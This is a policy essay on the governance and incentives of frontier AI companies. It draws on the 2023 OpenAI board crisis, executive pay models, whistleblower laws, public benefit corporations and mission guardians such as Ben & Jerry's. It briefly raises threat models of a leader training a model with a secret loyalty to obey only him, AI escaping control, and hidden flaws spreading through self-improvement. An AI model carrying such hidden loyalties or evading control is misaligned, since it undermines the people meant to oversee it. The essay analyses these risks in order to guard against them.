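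Murati's later testimony suggests the complaints had substance. She said that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She described her concerns as entirely about management, which is different from an attempt to seize power. A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust, but it is harder to persuade people to risk the company over bad management than over an imminent danger to the public.

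A more favourable account is that the staff stopped a reckless board. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, argues that employees have held OpenAI to account better than anyone else, because they understand the technology and are the first to notice misconduct. She would give employees control of the board. Her argument has some force, since nearly the whole staff signed the letter and the directors had given them no good reason to accept the decision.

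But the staff hadn't seen the case against Altman, because the directors had kept the memo secret. Altman's allies were telling employees that his removal was a coup, and the letter's first signatory had supplied much of the evidence against him. Many employees also held valuable shares. Staff showed in 2023 that they can overrule a board, which is a real check, but on this occasion it protected the leader. The same employees might have stopped a leader who openly asked them to help him seize power, but they were poorly placed to judge the board's accusation that Altman had concealed things.

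The board probably lost so quickly because it handled Altman's removal badly, and the institution's design explains much of that mishandling. The directors could not interview witnesses, brief an investor or prepare the staff without warning Altman, and they expected him to shut down their discussions if he was warned. More capable directors would have done better under the same charter, but they would still have had to choose between secrecy and preparation.

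### Making a dismissal hold

A charter can reduce that conflict by separating suspension from dismissal. For example, three of seven directors could suspend the chief executive for thirty days on full pay, and dismissing him would then take four votes. During the suspension he would have no power over witnesses' jobs, so the board could question them openly. He could also answer the charges, as the Supreme Court thought Cook should have been able to do. To prevent harassment, the charter could bar a second suspension on the same evidence. He could still phone his staff while suspended, so the board would need to publish at least an outline of its reasons on the first day.

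The board also needs information before it suspects a problem. Someone senior should report to it directly, and directors should have the right to speak to any employee without the chief executive's permission. At the trial, David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers, said that a board cannot accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. But directors can refuse it only if they have another way to learn the facts. Sutskever similarly concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

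A successor has to be ready to take over and to defend the dismissal. Each year the board could choose an interim leader who agrees in writing to serve. Before a dismissal, the board would show the interim leader the evidence and get their agreement to explain it to the staff. If nobody the staff respect will do this, the directors should learn it before they act, not over the following weekend, as OpenAI's board did after dismissing Sam Altman in 2023.

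The project needs enough money and computing power to last through the dispute. It could keep a reserve that only the board can spend, and its contracts could require the main supplier of computing power to continue for a year after any change of leader. Stopping an investor from hiring the staff is harder. California, where OpenAI is based, bans most agreements that prevent employees from joining a competitor, and agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff can break competition law. The project therefore has to rely mainly on employees wanting to stay.

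Employees are more likely to stay if they trust the people who judged the evidence. They could elect a few colleagues to read it in confidence and report whether it was serious, without revealing the witnesses. This would have let people the staff had chosen read Murati's complaints, and it might have persuaded the directors that their case was too weak. Either outcome would have been better than a contest over whose account reached the staff first.

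If AI systems replace most of the staff, a dismissed leader won't be able to threaten a mass resignation, but the systems may still follow his orders. The charter should require that his access to the models, the data centres and the model specification end as soon as the board votes to suspend or dismiss him, and that the people who cut it off do not report to him.

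## Incentives for leaders, staff and overseers

A board has less need to dismiss people whose own interests lead them to do the job properly. Businesses usually try to create such interests by paying for results. Managers get shares, which make them richer when the company grows, and teams get bonuses for finishing a product on time. This method is poorly suited to an AI project because some of the most important results are very hard to see.

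### When only one task can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. The employer sees only imperfect signals of what the employee has done. Suppose that x₁ is a signal of progress towards a product launch and x₂ is a signal of safety. A simple pay contract would be

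pay = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂,

where b is a fixed salary and the a's are bonus rates. If nobody has a usable measure of safety, a₂ has to be zero. In the simplest version of the model, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for the launch then makes an hour on safety a waste of the employee's time, and she stops doing it.

Real employees have some professional pride, but the problem remains. Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week, half on new features and half on testing. The value of her week to the project is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each task, so neither task is worth much without the other. Her week is worth √(20 × 20) = 20. After the project offers a bonus for features, she works 45 hours on them and 5 on testing. She works 25 per cent longer, but her week is worth only √(45 × 5) = 15.

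A fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task accurately and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the argument that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores might neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. In general, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes for the same person's attention.

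Managers know an AI launch's date, user numbers and revenue within weeks, but they have no comparable measures for safety work. A year without a disaster may be due to care or luck, and a hidden loyalty might not be discovered until long after the people who missed it have received their bonuses.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting measurable tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong rewards only for the first. A project could pay its sales staff by results and its safety testers a fixed salary. The testers would also need the right to delay a launch, because the people around them would all earn more if it went ahead. This division doesn't work for the chief executive, who is responsible for both launches and safety and often owns more shares than anyone else.

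### A $100 million stake and a $1 trillion disaster

Suppose that a chief executive holds $100 million in shares, and that releasing a new model would raise their value by 20 per cent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the model causes a disaster that makes the shares worthless and costs other people $1 trillion. In millions of dollars, he expects to gain

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8,

or about $19 million. Everyone else expects to lose 1 per cent of $1 trillion, which is $10 billion, or more than 500 times as much. The model might also do the public a lot of good, and if that good were worth more than $10 billion, releasing it could be the right decision. But his shares give him the same reason to release it either way.

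He would profit on average as long as the chance of disaster was below one in six. That threshold is the same whether his shares are worth $100 million or $20 billion, because the possible gain and loss grow in proportion. Giving a leader a bigger stake therefore doesn't make him more careful about a choice like this.

Boards can defer a leader's pay for years or reserve the right to take back past pay (clawback). Courts can also make him pay for harm he causes. Suppose he has received $50 million in past pay and owns another $250 million in property and investments.

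| Arrangement | Result if all goes well | Result after a disaster | Expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can sell his shares straight after the release | +$20m | +$20m | $20m |
| He must keep his shares for ten years | +$20m | −$100m | $18.8m |
| He must also repay his past pay | +$20m | −$150m | $18.3m |
| He is liable for everything he owns | +$20m | −$400m | $15.8m |
| He has no shares, only $100m in cash due in ten years, which he loses after a disaster | 0 | −$100m | −$1m |

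Deferral, clawback and liability can't take more than he has. To make the release a bad bet for him, they would have to cost him about $1.98 billion (0.99 × 20 ÷ 0.01), nearly five times his fortune.

The cash arrangement does better because he gains nothing from a rising share price. Even so, he expects to lose only $1 million by releasing the model, and he may well think being remembered as the person who launched it is worth that much. He would also have a financial reason to hold back models that are useful and reasonably safe.

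The evidence from banks is fairly consistent with this. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculates that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both firms collapsed. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no sign that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' shareholdings brought their interests closer to those of other shareholders, and some sign that they did worse. Pensions and deferred cash look more promising. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more of their wealth in these forms, relative to shares, had a lower risk of default. This link may not be causal, because cautious banks may prefer to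 pay people this way.

Clawback can also shift misconduct to areas the rule doesn't cover, as the multitask model predicts. Chan, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that adopted clawback for misstated accounts. Managers manipulated the accounting less, but made more changes to the business itself to improve the figures, such as cutting research.

All of these penalties depend on someone being able to enforce them. A leader who used AI to take over the government would control the courts that were supposed to claw back his pay. Releasing such a model should therefore require the consent of other people who don't have the same stake. If seven directors each held $100 million in shares, they would all have the same reason to approve the release, so requiring five votes would add little protection.

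### Leaders who promise to give the money away

Actual stakes can be much larger than the one in the example. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price. Their holdings are almost equal, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. A board can do little to change incentives this large by adjusting a salary. Dario Amodei's pay for 2025, nearly $18 million according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, was less than 0.1 per cent of his stake.

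A founder who kept the promise would still have $4 billion, and a 20 per cent rise in the share price would earn him $800 million. He would also want the other $16 billion to grow before he gave it away. That motive might be stronger than greed, because a second billion dollars would add little to his comfort, but he may believe that donating it would save as many lives as donating the first.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a well-known advocate of earning a lot in order to give it away. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that he and Amodei both joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least a tenth of their income. FTX later went bankrupt and Bankman-Fried went to prison. The organisation has about 12,000 members, so his case is weak evidence about donors in general, but it is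 a good reason not to relax oversight of leaders who have taken a pledge.

The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable, and they have not yet set dates or chosen recipients, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The pledge would change their incentives more if they gave the shares early and irrevocably to a foundation they did not control, and the foundation then sold them and bought a broad mix of investments.

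Each founder could donate 98 per cent of the ordinary shares he held at the listing and have as much power as before. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. World Journal explains that a founder keeps his say in how they use it as long as he retains 2 per cent of those ordinary shares, a stake worth about $400 million at the offer price.

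Large gifts may also influence people outside the project. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public-benefit purposes, including a company fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told the newspaper that such organisations tend to change their programmes to suit "where the money is". A charity that studies the dangers of AI and hopes for a gift of Anthropic shares has a reason not to publish anything that would lower the share price.

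### Leaders who want something else

Sam Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI and earns about $76,000 a year there, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, while Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports that Altman told Vanity Fair that if putting OpenAI's mission first makes the share price drop, "then it falls". A drop would reduce the value of Brockman's stake, so it is easier for Altman to accept.

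Yet Altman now regrets turning down the shares, and calls the decision a "big trust-destroying thing". Perhaps people who can't see a financial motive wonder what the real one is. The board's complaints about him in 2023 had little to do with shares. A leader may want to be the first to build AGI, to be admired for it, or to remain indispensable. Clawing back pay or deferring it for ten years doesn't address these motives.

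The project can limit how much power and credit a leader gets from the post. A fixed term gives the leader less power to defend, and requiring several people to sign every major decision makes it harder for the leader to take all the credit. The project could also publish its reasons for delaying a model, so that it gets some public recognition for being cautious.

Leaders' outside interests need rules too. Altman's wealth comes largely from investments in other companies, including Reddit, Stripe and the fusion developer Helion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that an employer should restrict outside activities most strictly when performance on the job is hardest to measure, and it is very hard to measure how safely someone runs an AI project. The charter could require a leader to sell these investments, or at least to stay out of decisions that affect them.

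### Staff who could lose their shares

An ordinary employee can't release a model alone, but he can object to a release, and his shares affect whether he does. AI companies typically grant shares or options that vest over several years. An employee who quits or is fired loses whatever has not vested.

Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The unvested $48.1 billion would come to about $9 million each if spread evenly over the company's 5,300 staff. The distribution must be very uneven, since many staff joined recently, but the average gives some idea of what an employee might risk by antagonizing a manager.

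Even vested shares can keep people quiet. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they would lose money if a scandal came out before then. Shares also gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back in 2023.

Anthropic gives employees some votes through a special class of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as allocating these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. The rule favours people who will keep less of the money, though their chosen causes would still benefit from a higher share price.

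OpenAI went further and put vested shares at risk. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise.

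That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that said confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but most of the dangers that worried the signatories didn't involve breaking the law.

### Laws that protect whistleblowers

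California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses. A board with this channel would depend less on its chief executive for information than OpenAI's did in 2023.

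The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovered a secret loyalty might not qualify. It covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not a public warning like Kokotajlo's. The law also defines catastrophic risk mainly in terms of weapons, crimes that AI commits without human supervision, and AI that escapes control. A chief executive who trained a model to obey only him might not be creating a catastrophic risk under this definition, because the model would still be under his control.

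A federal bill would be broader in some respects. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees as well as contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also cover a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in that month's elections. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one meets in January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

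Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of speaking up can tell who is right.

Money seems to make people more willing to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where someone who reveals fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Formal protection for those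 who report may not be enough, since 82 per cent of the employees in the study who gave their names said that they had been forced out or had lost much of their role.

A reward based on fines would be too small to make up for what an AI company's staff risk by reporting it. California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward and caps fines at $1 million per violation. If the state paid them 30 per cent of the fine, the highest share that American financial regulators offer, an employee would get at most $300,000 per violation for risking perhaps $9 million in unvested shares.

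A project could promise in its contracts never to cancel an employee's vested shares because of what they say. It could also let unvested shares continue to vest if it dismisses an employee within two years after they make a safety report, unless an independent panel finds that the dismissal had another cause. This would sometimes reward people who made a weak complaint to protect themselves, so the panel should be able to reject reports made in bad faith. That drawback seems small compared with the value of hearing about a secret loyalty early.

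### Overseers with nothing to gain

The people who vote on a launch should not profit from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who choose most of its board as "financially disinterested", and the trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee. But under a policy the company adopted in September 2026, directors who are not employees will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, according to Financial Express, so more than three quarters of their pay depends on the share price. The amounts are probably too small to sway wealthy directors, but the company could remove the conflict at almost no cost by paying them entirely in cash.

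Requiring overseers to be disinterested rules out many of the people who understand frontier AI best, because they own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Anthropic's trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical knowledge can still ask good questions, but they need their own advisers to tell them whether the answers are true.

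Time may be an even bigger constraint. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk consists of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's experience in a heavily regulated industry is useful, but he already has a very demanding job.

A good voting rule can fail if directors are inattentive. The earlier board of seven, where three votes force a pause, catches 97 per cent of real dangers if each director recognises them 70 per cent of the time. If the directors only skim the safety reports and each recognises a danger 30 per cent of the time, the board catches 35 per cent. A director who expects the other six to read carefully has little reason to do so himself, so all seven may end up skimming.

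Full-time overseers with fixed pay and their own technical staff would be a better choice for a project this important. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $7.6 million an hour. A year's pay for seven overseers at $1 million each would cost less than one hour's revenue. The charter should fix their pay, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome vote, and should bar them from taking a job with the project for several years after they step down.

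A fixed salary doesn't motivate overseers to work hard, and bonuses would bring back the multitask problem. Overseers paid for each danger they reported would report too many. Reputation may be the best remaining motive. If the project published each overseer's votes and reasons after a delay, overseers would get credit for catching an obvious warning and would have to explain missing one.

### Vetting people who want power

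All these arrangements would matter less if a project could avoid hiring people who want to misuse it. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates for a senior post would abuse it, and that vetting flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. Rejecting everyone flagged would exclude four dangerous candidates and nine or ten harmless ones, and would reduce the share of dangerous candidates in the pool from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

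A real process would probably do much worse, because ambitious people can learn what the examiners want to hear. If it flagged only 20 per cent of the dangerous candidates, 4.5 per cent of those who passed would be dangerous, and the vetting would have achieved almost nothing. Intelligence services have struggled with this for decades. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Vetting is even less likely to catch someone who comes to want control only after years in the post, because that person would have nothing to hide at the interview.

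Generosity is also weak evidence, since a person who wants power above all will give away money to get it. Past conduct is better evidence. The board should ask former subordinates whether the candidate punished people who disagreed with him, and former directors whether he told them bad news promptly. It should also find out whether he has ever handed over a powerful position on time. The board should collect this evidence itself, because the referees a candidate chooses will mostly be his friends.

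Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. A chief executive who vets board candidates could keep strong critics out by rejecting them as too ambitious. Rejected candidates should get written reasons and be able to appeal to a panel that the chief executive does not appoint.

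## Incentives for the institution as a whole

Even careful overseers on fixed pay have to keep the project in business. Frontier AI is so expensive to develop that a project needs investors, suppliers and customers, and any of them can push it towards choices that nobody inside wants.

Anthropic's contracts put it under pressure to grow or raise money. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. It will also pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models. At full capacity, the SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, equal to 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion,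 against $131 billion in hand. The company could survive a few bad months, but it can't meet its commitments without growing very fast or raising much more money.

Customers can leave for a less careful supplier. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wonders whether American companies will loosen their models' restrictions as competition grows from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

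The pace of its rivals may be an AI company's strongest incentive. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI takes over the work of improving itself. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that such self-improvement could pass hidden flaws from one model to the next and leave too little time to test new ones. Anthropic therefore expects competition to push it towards something it considers dangerous.

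### What public benefit status requires

One remedy is to free directors from having to maximise profit. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Boston 25 News, argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed other considerations.

The law does little to make directors use this freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the PBC statute doesn't specify how much weight directors should give to shareholders, other people the company affects and the stated public benefit. A decision satisfies the law if the directors are informed, they have no personal stake in it, and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

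Only shareholders can sue a PBC for failing to benefit the public, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, that stake would have cost $7.6 billion. Shareholders in a listed company need only shares worth $2 million, but few would sue to make the company give up profit for the public's benefit. Fried and Reiter cite a 2022 review by practising lawyers that found no case law on PBCs, and Delaware's courts have still not explained how directors should balance the three interests.

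Public benefit status is therefore closer to a permission than a duty. In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026) and warns investors that it may not achieve that purpose.

OpenAI's charter is stricter. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California apparently required this when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and they can intervene if the company breaks their conditions. They have authority over OpenAI because it began as a non-profit, so a company founded as an ordinary PBC has no equivalent overseer. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices have the will, means or political influence to enforce the conditions.

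In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its non-profit with shares in the company but no control over it. Former employees and outside groups objected, and OpenAI kept the non-profit in charge after talks with the two attorneys general. This is the best evidence that non-profit control can bind a company, because officials with no stake in its profits defended a restriction that its leaders wanted to drop.

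How much they saved is less certain. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* points out that the boards of the non-profit and the company overlap heavily and that many of their members joined after Sam Altman's return. It concludes that operational power lies increasingly with the chief executive.

### A cap at 100 times

The attorneys general let OpenAI remove its cap on investors' profits. Griffin recounts that OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019, after its non-profit raised only $137 million of the $1 billion in donations it hoped for. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit.

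An investor who put in $10 million could therefore take out at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $600 million, the investor kept all of it, but if it grew to $3 billion, the non-profit received the $2 billion above that limit.

A cap like this discourages only gambles on enormous gains. Suppose the same investor can back a cautious plan, which is certain to make the stake worth $500 million, or a reckless one with a 10 per cent chance of $10 billion and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $1 billion on average, twice as much as the cautious one. With the cap, it is worth only $100 million. But if the reckless plan offers a 60 per cent chance of $1 billion, it is worth $600 million with or without the cap, so the investor prefers it either way. A lower cap would discourage more gambles but attract less money.

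The cap lasted about six years. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, made new funding conditional on its removal. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would remove the cap, and did so in October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company and a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a certain value.

To see what the non-profit may have given up, suppose that the caps of all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion and that the non-profit received nothing until they had been paid in full. The $1 trillion is invented, and the table ignores the warrant.

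| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the change leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy, which is the case the cap was meant for. The change also gives the non-profit's directors a reason to want ordinary profits, since a higher share price means more money for causes they favour.

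### Sharing the gains

A windfall commitment works like a cap, except that the company promises to give away part of its own profits above a very high threshold, such as half of everything over $500 billion a year. Making this promise costs the company almost nothing while such profits are remote. If they arrive, the company will have a strong incentive to reinterpret the promise and enough money to defend its reading in court. The commitment is more likely to hold if it is a contract with named beneficiaries who can sue.

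Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News. The pledge is more dependable than a windfall commitment because it doesn't require the company to reach any threshold. But the other shareholders still keep up to 95 cents of every extra dollar, so they have nearly as much reason to race as before.

Selling shares widely, as Bostrom proposes, might do more to change what the owners want. Take a company worth $1 trillion and a launch that would add $200 billion to its value. The launch also has a 1 per cent chance of making the company worthless and wiping $50 trillion off the value of other companies. An investor who owns 5 per cent of this company and nothing else expects to gain

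0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4,

or $9.4 billion. A fund that owns 5 per cent of every company also expects to lose 1 per cent of $2.5 trillion on its other holdings, or $25 billion, so it should oppose the launch.

This protection is partial, since a fund's accounts don't record deaths or the losses of people who own no shares. It also depends on the fund having votes, and the Los Angeles Times's commentary on Anthropic's offering complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run.

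### Guardians who do too little or too much

If investors can't be relied on to protect the mission, an organisation might give a trustee or director the power to overrule them. These mission guardians can put the organisation's stated purpose above investors' returns. Fried and Reiter examine guardians who choose their own successors, as the directors of OpenAI's non-profit do.

Critics usually say that such guardians will do too little, giving way because they need investors' money and the cooperation of founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot remove them, and no contract can reward them for benefiting humanity because the goal is too open-ended. They may therefore misjudge what the mission requires, or how much power they have, and harm both the investors and the mission.

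Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians had a purpose sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that both kinds of harm occurred at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

### Ice cream in Israel

The consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-member Ben & Jerry's board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

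In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not legally stop supplying the territories. The chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever had appointed, added against the wishes of the Ben & Jerry's board that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

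At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value, although the company also published disappointing results around that time. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

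They then sued Unilever and won some concessions. Unilever agreed to provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, later, to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct help for them. The two sides were soon in court again over whether Unilever had kept its word.

In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

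### One ice cream company and one AI company

Two failures are too few to show that guardians usually fail. If each company had only a 25 per cent chance of such a failure, two out of two would fail one time in sixteen, and at least two out of three would fail about one time in six. There is also no comparison group, and boards that answer to investors sometimes start damaging controversies too. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

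OpenAI is an imperfect example of guardians who did too much for the mission. The board's complaints about Altman in 2023 were largely about honesty and management, and investors only came close to heavy losses. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI may have become less safe because Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati eventually left to start competing companies. That is plausible, but both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

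Ben & Jerry's also supports nearly the opposite conclusion, that the guardians failed because they had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the company's structure exposed its mission to an unchecked parent company. Unilever could give away the Israeli business and stop paying the charitable foundation linked to the board, and its successor could rewrite the rules on who might serve as a director.

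Both readings fit the facts, because the directors could start a fight with Unilever but not win it. OpenAI's board was in the same position in November 2023. A better design might give guardians narrower powers they can exercise themselves, such as stopping a particular release. OpenAI's non-profit now has a safety committee with that power, so its directors no longer have to choose between dismissing the chief executive and doing nothing.

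### Foundations that own companies

Guardians seem to do better in companies that foundations control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and a similar foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. In the United States, a charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80 per cent of the votes in Hershey, the chocolate maker. Novo Nordisk and Hershey both have outside investors and have prospered for decades, so a company can prosper under self-appointed guardians.

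Fried and Reiter reply that these foundations want much the same thing as investors. The Hershey trust needs dividends to pay for its school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs them to pay for medical research. Fried and Reiter also cite scholars who find that Novo Nordisk pursues profit much as its competitors do. So foundation-owned firms show that guardians can supervise a large business competently, but not that they would give up a large profit to protect the public.

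Other companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the shares, and a separate trust holds 93 per cent of the votes. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has a similar arrangement. An AI project could do the same only if revenue or public money could cover its computing costs.

The main argument for guardians is that without them there may be nobody inside the company with both the duty and the power to stop a profitable but dangerous product. Fried and Reiter accept that such a check could be valuable, because governments have a limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology. Guardians' successes are also easy to miss, because few people hear about it when an owner drops a harmful plan after a private objection, as Unilever may have done with the Vermont factory. Public fights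 get more attention, so judging guardians by those fights makes them look worse than they are.

Anthropic compromised by letting a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust that elects most of its directors. Fried and Reiter think this will discourage the trustees from acting unreasonably but also make them more likely to do too little. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can help society much, since rivals without guardians will quickly take up the profitable projects those companies abandon.

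### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite, Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had released one as good or better.

Anthropic in effect answers the criticism by saying that one company's restraint achieves little. According to thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

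A simple example shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Two companies are each worth $100 billion. If both continue, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that makes both worthless. If only one pauses, the chance falls to 9 per cent, but it loses 30 per cent of its value to its rival. If both pause, the chance falls to 4 per cent and each loses 5 per cent of its value. The table gives the expected value of the first company.

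| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | $91.2 billion | $63.7 billion |
| Company continues | $118.3 billion | $90 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off continuing. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and end up with $90 billion each. If both had paused, each would have had $91.2 billion. The example leaves out everyone else, who would benefit far more from the lower risk.

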